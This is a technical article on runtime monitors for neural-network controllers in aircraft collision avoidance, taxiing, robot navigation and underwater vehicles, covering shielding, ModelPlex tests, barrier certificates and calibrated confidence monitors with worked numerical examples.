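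A real aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, so the system rounds its measurements to the nearest one. If the 41 values for the intruder's direction are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the measured direction by up to 4.5 degrees. After rounding, the output always matches a table entry, but that entry may not suit the actual situation.

Christensen and colleagues note that the original tables interpolate between grid points instead, but Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as rounding. The difference can change the advisory. Jeannin and colleagues show a cell in which interpolation makes one advisory the best in the middle, although it is not the best at any corner. A system that rounds would never output that advisory there. Under Damour and colleagues' rule, it would be an error if only the advisories at the corners are acceptable.

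For this problem, engineers may not need a network at all. Boniol and colleagues converted the tables into decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions about the input that merge repeated branches. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and the diagrams give the same advisory for every entry, so there is no approximation to monitor. The diagrams store only the winning advisory and not the scores behind it, so they cannot yet handle several intruders at once. They also have to be built from a finished table, which most learned controllers don't have.

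### Proven regions around known examples

Without a table, engineers need another definition of a right answer. Păsăreanu and colleagues used labelled examples in their 2018 study of contracts. They ran an ACAS Xu network on 2,662,704 inputs, checked the advisories, and used a clustering algorithm to group nearby inputs with the same correct advisory. Each group defines a region with a centre and a radius. An exact solver then tried to prove that the network gives the centre's advisory everywhere in the region.

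In 125 of the 177 regions with proofs, the network never gives a wrong advisory. In the other 52, the proof rules out only particular wrong advisories, which can be enough. For example, a car's network mistaking a green light for yellow is easier to tolerate than mistaking it for red.

One of the contracts reads

$$|x_1-0.19|+|x_2-0.31|+|x_3-0.28|+|x_4-0.33|+|x_5-0.33| \le 0.28 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{clear of conflict}$$

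where the five inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and heading and the two speeds, all rescaled. A monitor can check this with a few subtractions. The input (0.25, 0.31, 0.20, 0.33, 0.40) is 0.21 from the centre, so the proof applies. If the first value rises to 0.35, the distance becomes 0.31 and the proof no longer applies.

Regions built around examples leave gaps, so a monitor has to store the proven regions and reject every input outside them. The contracts also depend on the assumption that every input in a region has the same correct advisory as the examples in it. The solver proves that the network gives the same advisory throughout the region, so if the correct advisory changes partway across, the network is wrong in part of the region.

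### Shielding only where the proof fails

Corsi and colleagues define right answers by a safety rule instead, for example that a robot must not turn towards an obstacle next to it. A shield checks each action against such rules and replaces any action that breaks one. They had trained more than 250 agents on a simple two-dimensional navigation task and refuted the safety of the best five, despite 100 collision-free trials. In a further test, these five agents had collision rates of 0.2% to 0.6% without a shield and no collisions with one. Running the shield at every step took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as running the agent alone, and most of that time was spent on actions the shield left unchanged, since it changed only 5% to 11% of them.

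Verification-guided shielding runs the shield only in the unproven regions. A sampling algorithm called ε-ProVe first splits the input space and labels a region safe if none of its samples breaks the rule. This takes four to eight minutes per agent. Samples can miss a violation, so an exact tool, Marabou, then checks the regions labelled safe and reclassifies any where it finds a counterexample. This takes about two hours.

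The navigation task had about 60,000 small unproven regions per agent, and searching them at every step would have used up much of the computing time saved. Corsi and colleagues therefore merged neighbouring regions into larger blocks. These blocks include some safe inputs, for which the shield runs unnecessarily, but they still cover every unproven input.

| Task | Steps with the guided shield active | Time with constant shield | Time with guided shield | Overhead saved |
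|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional navigation | 29–45% | 31–40× | 13–22× | 41–65% |
| Robot navigation without a map | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 21–71% |

The times are multiples of the agent's time without a shield. The lookup seems to account for part of the remaining overhead. One agent in the robot task needed the shield on only 1.3% of steps but still took 1.6 times as long as without it.

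For the robot task, Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact check to save time, so those regions rest on sampling alone. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* also relies on sampling to certify its small safety module, and states what the resulting guarantee is worth. With probability at least $\delta$, no more than a fraction $\rho$ of the certified volume is in fact unsafe. The rate of safety violations $\beta$ then satisfies

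$$\beta \le \rho\,\bar d\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the certified share of the input space, and $\bar d$ measures how strongly the robot concentrates on its most visited inputs. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1% and $\mu$ is 90%. A robot that visits all inputs evenly has $\bar d = 1$, so at most 0.09% of its steps are unsafe. If its most visited inputs come up 50 times as often as they would under even visits, the limit rises to 4.5%, because the few unsafe inputs may be among those it visits most. The robots in the paper's experiments had no violations with the shield in place.

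### Inputs that the sensors get wrong

All these monitors look up a measured input, and measurements contain errors. Suppose the verifier could not prove the box from 4,000 to 4,500 feet of distance, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 200 feet. A reading of 4,600 feet is outside the box, but the intruder may be at 4,400 feet. Engineers can catch such cases by widening the box to 3,800 to 4,700 feet. If they widen every unproven box by the largest possible error on each side, a reading outside the widened boxes guarantees that the true value is outside the original ones.

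Widening a box increases its volume by a larger factor when there are more inputs. In the example, the box becomes 1.8 times as wide. The same widening in every dimension would increase the volume almost sixfold with three inputs and 19-fold with five. Neighbouring boxes overlap as they widen, so the total volume they cover grows by less than that, but isolated boxes grow by the full factor.

Even with wide boxes, a sensor error can lead to a wrong advisory, because the network receives the same wrong reading as the monitor. The reading and the true state may lie in different proven boxes that require different advisories, in which case the network's advisory is right for the reading but perhaps wrong for the aircraft. To prevent this, engineers can prove that each output is acceptable for every true state within the sensor's error, or they can add the borders between advisories to the list.

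These checks all require a largest possible error. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues model the error in the intruder's measured position with a normal distribution, which has no maximum. Widening the boxes by three standard deviations in one dimension covers 99.7% of readings. With one reading a second and independent errors, a reading would fall outside that margin about once every six minutes.

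### A correct advisory now and a collision later

A proof about one decision does not cover the decisions that follow. Puthumanaillam and colleagues object that a tool that checks only the network's outputs leaves out what the aircraft does next. Their method alternates between two tools. One finds every advisory the network could give for the current set of states, and the other computes the set of states the aircraft could reach next under those advisories.

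Jeannin and colleagues ran into this problem with "clear of conflict". Because this advisory leaves the pilot free to climb or descend, they count it as safe only if a safe advisory will still exist one second later. In one counterexample, two aircraft are 17,500 feet apart, approaching head-on, and will meet in about seven seconds. The table gives "clear of conflict". A second later it can issue an advisory to descend, but the pilot takes three more seconds to react, and by then a near collision is unavoidable. A network that copied this table entry perfectly would pass the subset test, and the check module would let it act.

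A monitor can reduce this risk by looking ahead. The one in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) computes a set that contains every state the system could reach within a short time, then checks whether a safety certificate (a function that serves as a proof of safety, often a neural network) remains valid throughout that set. If the certificate does not, the monitor raises the alarm while the system is still inside the certified region. How far ahead the monitor has to look depends on how much time the fallback needs.

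## Monitors that check whether the real system matches the verified model

Suppose a tool proved a controller safe in every box, leaving no unproven region to list. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out, the proof would still cover the physical machine only to the extent that the model describes it adequately. The differences between the two can come from many places. Li and colleagues gave each assumption in their survey one or more labels and grouped the labels into four categories:

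| Category | What it covers | Share of labels | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Simplifications, how well the model fits the machine, properties of neural networks | 53.8% | Deceleration stays constant within each time step |
| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults, outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% | The vehicle ahead stays still |
| Physical | Starting states, real-world physics, actuator limits, timing | 18.7% | The car starts far enough away to stop |
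| Interface and estimation | Sensors and perception | 8.5% | The distance estimate is within one metre of the truth |

Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. Starting states account for only 6% of the labels, but many safety proofs depend on them, and one check at the start is enough if the sensors can measure the state. An assumption about motion needs at least two measurements, one before and one after. Some sensing assumptions need only a counter. For example, Li and colleagues cite a safety proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay that holds if no more than a set number of measurements go missing in any stretch of a given length. The one-metre assumption in the table is harder to check because the monitor needs a second source for the true distance. No current observation can confirm that the vehicle ahead will stay still.

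### Turning a proof into an arithmetic test

ModelPlex is a method for checking assumptions about motion, timing and control decisions. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start from a proven hybrid model, which combines a controller's separate decisions with continuous physics. They derive the monitor from it in five steps:

1. Write a model $\alpha$ of one control cycle. The controller picks a command within stated limits, and the physics then runs for at most a set time.
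2. Prove that every run of the model that starts in a permitted state, however many cycles it lasts, ends in a safe state.
3. Write a formula which is true of two successive measured states if some run of the model leads from the first to the second.
4. Simplify the formula with a theorem prover, which reduces the endless loop to a single cycle, solves the equations of motion and eliminates the remaining unknowns.
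5. Collect whatever the prover could not show to be true for all values. These leftovers contain only arithmetic on measured quantities, and together they form the test.

A theorem guarantees that the latest state is safe if the system starts in a permitted state and every successive pair of measurements passes the test. Each passed test shows that the model could have made the same move as the system. Together, these moves form a complete run of the model, and the proof in step 2 covers every such run. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to a safety model for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at run time by plugging in the measurements.

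Mitsch and Platzer considered and rejected two simpler monitors. The first checks the safety property itself, so it raises its alarm too late. The second checks the invariant, a condition that every cycle of the model preserves and that the proof relies on. Once the invariant has failed, the proof no longer guarantees that the controller can recover, and an invariant that still holds does not show whether the machine is behaving like the model.

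### A test for a braking car

The following example adapts Mitsch and Platzer's test for a water tank. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance $d$ and speed $v$. At least every 0.1 seconds, the controller chooses a deceleration $a$ of up to 8 metres per second squared. At full braking, the car needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop. The model permits a command only if the car will still have that much room 0.1 seconds later:

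$$0 \le a \le 8, \qquad d - 0.1v + 0.005a \;\ge\; \frac{(v-0.1a)^2}{16}$$

If the car starts with enough room to stop, every permitted command preserves that room. Full braking is always permitted, so the controller never runs out of options. The rest of the test compares the new measurements, $d^+$ and $v^+$, with the motion that the model predicts after $t$ seconds:

$$v^+ = v - at, \qquad d^+ = d - vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 0.1, \qquad v^+ \ge 0$$

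Suppose a car is 30 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, and its controller chooses a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. The model predicts that after 0.1 seconds the car will be travelling at 19.6 metres per second and will be 28.02 metres away. It would then need 24.01 metres to stop, so the command passes. If the next measurements match the prediction, the whole test passes.

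If the car is only 26.5 metres away and the controller chooses not to brake, then in 0.1 seconds the car would be 24.5 metres away and need 25 metres to stop. The first formula fails, so the monitor can reject the command before it reaches the brakes. With full braking, the car would have 24.54 metres left and need 23.04 to stop. Mitsch and Platzer call this part of the test a controller monitor. It does not depend on how the controller chose its command, so the controller can be a neural network of any size.

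On ice, the first car again chooses a deceleration of 4, but its tyres deliver only 2. The new speed is 19.8 instead of the predicted 19.6, at a distance of 28.01 metres. A monitor that checked only for enough stopping room would raise no alarm, because by the model's formula the car needs just 24.5 metres. What Mitsch and Platzer call a model monitor does raise one, because the new speed doesn't match the prediction. If the ice has also halved the maximum braking, the car really needs 49 metres, so the alarm is correct but the fallback, full braking, can no longer prevent a collision.

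The fallback's proof relied on the model that the alarm has just shown to be wrong. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a monitor detects a violation of the model through its physical effects, and that, in the model, the system could recover if the fallback stepped in when the violation began. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which accepts a command only if the system will stay within the invariant until the next cycle even if its motion deviates from the model by up to a fixed bound. They stress that no method can guarantee safety if the deviation is unbounded. Even this monitor would have accepted the command on ice, because one cycle of half-strength braking still left the car with more room than the model requires. To cover brakes that stay weak, engineers would have to model the weaker brakes, and the car would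 have to start braking much earlier.

Real sensor readings would also never match the predictions exactly, so a usable test needs some tolerance. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.1 and the deceleration by 0.5, a second reading anywhere between 19.35 and 19.85 is consistent with the model, so the reading of 19.8 on ice now passes. A monitor that compares only consecutive readings could miss the same small discrepancy in every cycle, even though after one second the car would be travelling at 18 metres per second instead of 16. Comparing readings taken one second apart would reveal the difference.

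Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors on a simulated water tank whose controller sets the flow every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor caught a command that would have made the tank overflow. From 12 to 14 seconds, they added an unexpected inflow of 0.05 per second, which the controller monitor could not detect because the commands were fine. The model monitor raised an alarm at 14 seconds, when the tank had gained an extra tenth of its capacity. The fallback still worked because the disturbance was small.

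The tests run quickly because a computer only has to evaluate a formula. For the tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system, the newer version of the tool generated controller monitors in 0.3 to 23 seconds, with 12 to 163 arithmetic and logical operators each. Model monitors can be much larger. The one an older version generated for the speed-limit system had 19,850 operators, and the newer version had produced a model monitor only for the tank.

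### Monitoring a camera network by its outputs

ModelPlex needs measurements of every quantity that its model changes, including the position. The taxiing aircraft introduced earlier has only a camera and a neural network, Boeing's TaxiNet, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to that line. The accuracy of these estimates depends heavily on the light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet's heading estimates were right for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones.

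Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest requirement on the network's estimates that keeps the aircraft within 8 metres of the centre line and turned no more than 35 degrees from it. The analysis has four steps:

1. Divide the position into left, centre and right, and the heading into left, straight and right. The network then has nine possible estimates.
2. Model the controller, which can steer left, right or straight ahead, and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states with transitions between them.
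3. Check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. It does, so any remaining failure must come from perception.
4. Allow any estimate at every step, find all the sequences that lead to a failure, and forbid them.

The remaining sequences form the weakest requirement that ensures a network keeps the modelled aircraft safe. Any network that does not meet it can cause a failure.

One version of the requirement refers to both the true position and the estimate. For example, if the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the controller must steer left. Three of the nine estimates make it do so: the correct one, "right of centre, pointing right", and two wrong but harmless ones, "right of centre, straight" and "centre, pointing right". Engineers can test a network against this requirement on labelled images, but a monitor on the aircraft cannot check it without knowing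 the true position.

The run-time version refers only to the sequence of estimates. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight, and the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is left of centre. The controller steers right, so the aircraft ends up right of centre and pointing right. The monitor then accepts only the three estimates that produce a left turn. If the network repeats its mistake, the monitor raises an alarm before the controller acts on the estimate.

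The monitor can do this because each estimate determines a command, and in the model each command determines the next position exactly. In effect, it works out the aircraft's position from the starting position and the commands so far, without measuring it. The monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. With 101 position intervals instead of three, it has 301 states, which the tool took 82 seconds to compute. The monitor relies on a known starting point and exact motion, so if a tyre slips, the position it tracks will be wrong. Engineers could allow for slipping in the model, but that would make the requirement stricter, and there might be no sequence of estimates that satisfies it.

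Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed with a second tool that the monitored model never violates either safety limit. They used error rates from 11,108 images to estimate how often the monitor would intervene. The probability of an alarm approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that such a monitor is safe but can stop the system from operating.

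At the published error rates, this can happen quickly. When the aircraft is pointing straight, the network reports a heading to the left 30% of the time. With its other errors included, there is a 34% chance that the first image causes an unnecessary turn, and an 8% chance that the second sets off the alarm. Within the model, these alarms are justified, because the monitor rejects an estimate only when the resulting command would break a safety limit. Without the monitor, the modelled aircraft would fail just as often. The monitor turns those failures into stops, and only a better network can make the stops rarer. The coarse grid probably exaggerates the problem, since the right-hand interval runs from 2.7 to 8 metres and any further move to the right from there counts as leaving the taxiway.

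Checking images at run time can reduce the number of bad estimates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) extracts rules from the network's internal activity that identify images for which its estimate is likely to be wrong. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts or switches to a safe mode. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur about 0.6% of the time, but they probably aren't, because on a dark taxiway the next image is likely to be dark too.

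One approach replaces the camera and network with a table of error probabilities, while the monitor derived from the weakest requirement allows for any error. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024), in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, call these probabilistic and worst-case abstractions. The probabilistic approach depends on the test images being representative and on conditions staying the same. Watson and colleagues relax this by using a separate table for each lighting condition and bounding the risk for any order of bright and dark stretches. They also point out that once the network breaks its requirement, the worst-case analysis cannot quantify how safe the system still is.

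### Verifying a certificate only where the system goes

The safety certificate in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* is a barrier function $B$, which assigns a number to every state and has to meet three conditions. $B$ is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever $B(x) \ge 0$, its rate of change as the system moves must satisfy

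$$\dot B(x) + \alpha\big(B(x)\big) \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. On the boundary, where $B$ is zero, it therefore cannot be falling. A system that starts inside the boundary can never cross it, and all the unsafe states lie on the other side.

When $B$ is a neural network, a tool has to check these conditions over the whole state space, most of which the system will never visit. With a grid of 100 points per dimension, a six-dimensional space has $10^{12}$ points, but a single path through it needs only about 100 points. Checking only the states within reach at run time avoids most of that work. The monitor needs only limits on the controller's commands, not access to the controller.

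At each observation, the monitor expands a cone of reachable states step by step. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for the chosen period whether or not the certificate is valid. If it contains one, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe state for a point on the certificate's boundary. When the certificate $B$ is a ReLU network, it is linear on each piece of a divided state space, so the monitor can check each piece with simple inequalities. It starts with the piece that contains the boundary point and works outwards through neighbouring pieces inside the cone. If they all pass, the boundary still separates the current state from the unsafe states. If one fails, the monitor triggers the fallback.

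Each check takes time, during which the system keeps moving. If observations are $\varepsilon$ seconds apart and the fallback needs $h$ seconds, the monitor has to look $h + 2\varepsilon$ seconds ahead and finish each check within $\varepsilon$ seconds. One $\varepsilon$ covers the time spent computing, and the other covers the wait for the next result. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a fallback that needs five seconds, the monitor has to look 5.2 seconds ahead.

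In the experiment, a satellite approaches another while staying inside a safe region. Three numbers describe its relative position and three describe its velocity, and the controller adjusts the thrust every 0.1 seconds. A conventional tool proved two small certificates valid in 50 and 253 seconds. It ran for more than two hours on an eight-layer certificate without reaching an answer, and refuted a 16-layer one in six seconds.

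The monitor ran on 323 simulated approaches from random starting points. It raised no alarms for the two proven certificates. For the refuted one, the number of alarms depended on how far ahead it looked:

| Look-ahead | Approaches with an alarm | Approaches without one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | 318 |
| 8 s | 31 | 292 |
| 12 s | 68 | 255 |
| 16 s | 124 | 199 |
| 20 s | 181 | 142 |

The published counts for the eight-layer certificate do not always add up to 323, but its alarms also increased with longer look-aheads. Even with a 20-second look-ahead, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond control interval.

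A certificate with errors can still be useful in the parts of the space where it is valid. On 142 approaches, the monitor found no problem, although the certificate as a whole had failed verification. The 181 alarms are harder to interpret, because an alarm shows only that the certificate fails somewhere in the cone, which may include states the satellite will never reach. The experiment does not separate alarms that preceded real danger from the rest. A longer look-ahead gives the fallback more time, but it also widens the cone and takes in more of these unreached states. The method also slows down near the certificate's boundary, where it has more pieces to check and the fallback has less time to act.

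### What each monitor observes, and how far ahead it reaches

| Monitor | Must observe | Relies on without checking | Reach of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex, model monitor | Every quantity that the model changes, the command and the elapsed time | Accurate or bounded measurements | The state just measured |
| ModelPlex, prediction monitor | The same, before the command takes effect | A bound on how far the motion can deviate | The next control cycle |
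| TaxiNet output monitor | The network's estimates | The starting position and the model of motion | The next command |
| Certificate monitor | The full state | The model of motion and the limits on commands | The chosen period, up to 20 seconds in the experiment |

A monitor that observes less depends more on its model being accurate. On a slippery taxiway, a model monitor could detect that the aircraft had not moved as predicted only if another sensor, such as satellite positioning, supplied the true position. With that sensor, engineers could also use the more permissive version of the TaxiNet requirement, which refers to both the true position and the estimate.

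A guarantee that extends far ahead in time also depends on the model. The certificate monitor's 20-second guarantee holds only if the satellite stays inside the predicted cone. If a thruster pushes harder than its assumed limit, the satellite may leave the cone while every check of the certificate still passes. A ModelPlex test running alongside the certificate monitor could detect the mismatch at the next measurement.

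## Monitors that estimate conditions they cannot observe

Many machines have no second sensor to check the first. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the sea floor and uses sonar to avoid obstacles. One assumption behind its safety proof is

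$$|D_T - D_O| \le b$$

where $D_T$ is the true distance to an obstacle, $D_O$ is the distance that the obstacle detector outputs, and $b$ is a fixed error bound. The vehicle never has access to $D_T$, so a monitor on board cannot check this assumption. It can only estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and this estimate is the monitor's confidence.

Such estimates are possible because hidden quantities affect what the sensors read over time. Ruchkin and colleagues developed the idea in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* and tried it on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's position reading becomes less accurate as it speeds up:

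$$\hat p = p + c\,v$$

The proof holds only for some combinations of the starting position, the noise parameter $c$ and a second noise parameter. The monitor starts with a random sample of combinations, predicts the readings that each one would produce, and gives more weight to combinations whose predicted readings match the actual ones. If the combinations covered by the proof end up with 90% of the weight, the monitor outputs 0.9. While the car stands still, $v$ is zero, so the position readings contain no information about $c$.

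### Why an unusual-input score is not enough

Detectors of unusual inputs also produce a number, and European aviation regulators are interested in them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes some that compress an image, rebuild it and measure the error, and others that look for odd patterns of activity inside the network. These detectors all rely on the fact that networks tend to do worse on data unlike their training data.

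That tendency cannot establish whether a particular output is wrong, since a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it discards the network's wrong outputs. In the paper's experiments, ranking monitors by how well they spot unusual inputs did not identify the best one for detecting errors.

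An unusual-input score also has no fixed relation to a proof's conditions, such as the error bound $b$. To interpret the score, engineers have to collect runs in which they know the true distance and record how often the bound held at each score.

### From a formula to one number

The method has three steps:

1. Verify the system and write the assumptions behind the proof as a logical formula.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate its output.
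3. Combine the outputs with a function that fits the formula.

The formula matters because some assumptions are irrelevant at a given moment. The underwater vehicle's proof has six:

- $A_1$: the vehicle is in a state for which the proof succeeded.
- $A_2$: it moves as the model predicts.
- $A_3$: the error in the obstacle's distance is bounded.
- $A_4$: the errors in the pipeline's distance and direction are bounded.
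- $A_5$: the detector misses no obstacle.
- $A_6$: the detector reports no obstacle that is not there.

When the detector reports an obstacle, $A_5$ is irrelevant. When it reports none, $A_3$ and $A_6$ are. With $D$ for "obstacle detected", the condition is

$$(\neg D \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_5) \;\vee\; (D \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_6)$$

(The published formula swaps $A_5$ and $A_6$, contradicting the explanation before it.) A monitor that required all six assumptions at all times would produce a confidence estimate that is too low.

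For the second step, Ruchkin and colleagues use Platt scaling, which replaces a monitor's output $m$ with

$$m' = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\alpha \log\frac{m}{1-m} + \beta\big)}$$

Engineers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to data in which they know whether the assumption held. With $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=0$, the output stays the same. With $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta$ still 0, an output of 0.9 becomes 0.75, which corrects an overconfident monitor. Each monitor needs only its own data, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

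### Measuring calibration

A monitor is well calibrated if an assumption holds on about 90% of the occasions when the monitor outputs 0.9. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the output $M$ and the actual frequency:

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Pr(A \mid M) - M|\,\big]$$

This measure treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. For safety, overconfidence is worse, so Ruchkin and colleagues introduced the conservative calibration error, which is the largest amount by which the monitor overstates the probability:

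$$\text{CCE} = \max_{p}\big[\,p - \Pr(A \mid M = p)\,\big]$$

Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 on 80 of 100 occasions, and the assumption holds on 68 of those 80 (85%). It outputs 0.3 on the other 20, and the assumption holds on 10 of them (50%). The expected calibration error is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in either direction, is 0.2. The conservative error is 0.05 because it counts only overconfidence, and the larger gap comes from underconfidence.

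Good calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. If an assumption holds 78% of the time, a monitor that always outputs 0.78 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish moments when the assumption holds from moments when it fails. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the monitor gives a higher output to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5.

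### Multiplying the confidences

If two assumptions must both hold, the simplest combined confidence is the product $M_C = M_1 M_2$. This is exact for independent assumptions and perfectly calibrated monitors. For imperfect monitors with maximum calibration errors of at most $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, Ruchkin and colleagues prove that

$$\text{ECE} \le \max\Big[4\epsilon_1\epsilon_2,\;\; \sqrt{\text{Var}[M_1]\,\text{Var}[M_2]} + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \epsilon_1\epsilon_2\Big]$$

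With errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.04, the first term is 0.01. The second is

$$\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.04} + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.1425$$

so the combined confidence is off by at most 0.1425 on average.

The theorem requires the two assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. Each monitor must also contain all the relevant information about its own assumption, and knowing the combined confidence must not increase either monitor's variance. Ruchkin and colleagues found the variance condition hard to prove, but it held in all their experiments.

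Their guarantee against overconfidence is weaker. If the combined confidence is $x$, they prove only that both assumptions hold with a probability of at least

$$\max[0,\, x-\epsilon_1]\cdot\max[0,\, x-\epsilon_2]$$

For perfectly calibrated monitors, this is $x^2$. A combined confidence of 0.5 could then correspond to a true probability of 0.25, so the bound on the conservative error is 0.25. With errors of 0.05, the bound rises to 0.30.

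This bound is looser than necessary because the proof uses only the fact that neither output can be smaller than the product. When the product is fixed at $x$, one output rises as the other falls, so the product of their averages is at least $x$. For example, if the outputs are 1 and 0.5 half the time and 0.5 and 1 the other half, their product is always 0.5, but each averages 0.75, and $0.75^2$ is 0.5625. Under the theorem's conditions, perfectly calibrated monitors are therefore never overconfident in combination. With errors of 0.05, the same argument gives a bound of 0.0975 instead of 0.30.

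So far the confidence concerns the assumptions. To connect it with safety, Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the expected calibration error with respect to safety is at most

$$e_1 + e_2 + e_3$$

Here $e_1$ is an upper bound on how often the real system stays safe when it behaves in a way the model cannot reproduce, $e_2$ is an upper bound on how often the modelled system stays safe when the proof's assumptions fail, and $e_3$ is the combined monitor's calibration error with respect to the assumptions. The first two terms appear because a system can be safe without a proof. If a proof is so cautious that the system often stays safe when its assumptions fail, $e_2$ is large and the monitor is too pessimistic. This pessimism cannot cause overconfidence, so the bound on the conservative error also holds for safety, without $e_1$ or $e_2$.

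### A mountain car and an underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, one of them a car, each with two monitors. The state monitor estimates whether the proof covers the system's state and, for the car, its sensor noise. The model monitor tests whether the latest observations fit the model of motion.

The mountain car has to reach the top within 110 steps. The proof assumes the gentler of two possible hills, so the steeper one violates that assumption. The car's data came from 2,002 runs. The underwater vehicle approaches a pipeline, has to turn sharply, and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. A fin gets stuck and limits the turn in, on average, a third of the vehicle's 194 runs.

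The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. Lower calibration errors and a higher AUC are better. A negative conservative error means the monitor did not overstate safety in any group of outputs.

| Monitor | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUC | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: CCE | Vehicle: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.80 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.66 |
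| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.83 |

For the car, multiplying the two monitors' outputs roughly halved the calibration error. For the underwater vehicle, the product beat the state monitor by only 0.004, much less than the variation of 0.03 to 0.04 between repeated tests, but it reduced the worst overconfidence from 0.316 to 0.184. Logistic regression, which learns how to weigh the outputs, did as well or better on both calibration measures, but it needs data in which both monitors ran together.

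The theoretical bounds were much larger than the measured errors. The car's monitors had maximum calibration errors of 0.157 and 0.322, so the product bound exceeds 0.5, but the measured error with respect to the assumptions was 0.087. When the assumptions failed, the car still reached the top in time in 18% of cases. Using 0.18 for $e_1 + e_2$ and adding the measured 0.087 gives an end-to-end bound of 0.267, about twice the measured end-to-end error of 0.129.

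Ruchkin and colleagues also recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overconfidence but raised its expected error from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, the conservative error hardly changed, because the model monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious in its most confident predictions. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety. That seems right, since a fallback decision depends on the most confident predictions.

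### When fog affects two sensors

Fog can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. Suppose that there is fog 10% of the time, that each sensor stays within its error bound 98% of the time in clear air and 20% of the time in fog, and that the sensors are otherwise independent. Overall, each sensor is then within its bound 90.2% of the time.

| Requirement | Probability if the sensors were independent | Actual probability |
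|---|---|---|
| Both sensors are within their bounds | 81.4% | 86.8% |
| At least one sensor is within its bound | 99.0% | 93.6% |

Ruchkin and colleagues describe the independence assumption as conservative unless violations share a cause. But when two conditions must both hold, a shared cause makes the assumption conservative, because failures coincide and multiplying the two probabilities understates the chance that both sensors work. The assumption is dangerous when the sensors are redundant and the proof needs only one to work. It then puts the risk that both fail at 1%, when it is really 6.4%.

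The product of two monitors' outputs is too high when one condition tends to fail while the other holds. If exactly one of two conditions fails at any time, and each fails half the time, two calibrated monitors may both output 0.5. Their product is 0.25, but the probability that both conditions hold is zero.

The monitors' outputs can also be wrong in fog. Suppose neither monitor detects fog, and both always output 0.902. Each is perfectly calibrated over all weather, but in fog the product of their outputs is still 0.81, while the probability that both sensors are within their bounds is 0.04. Multiplying the outputs cannot correct this error, because neither output contains any information about the fog.

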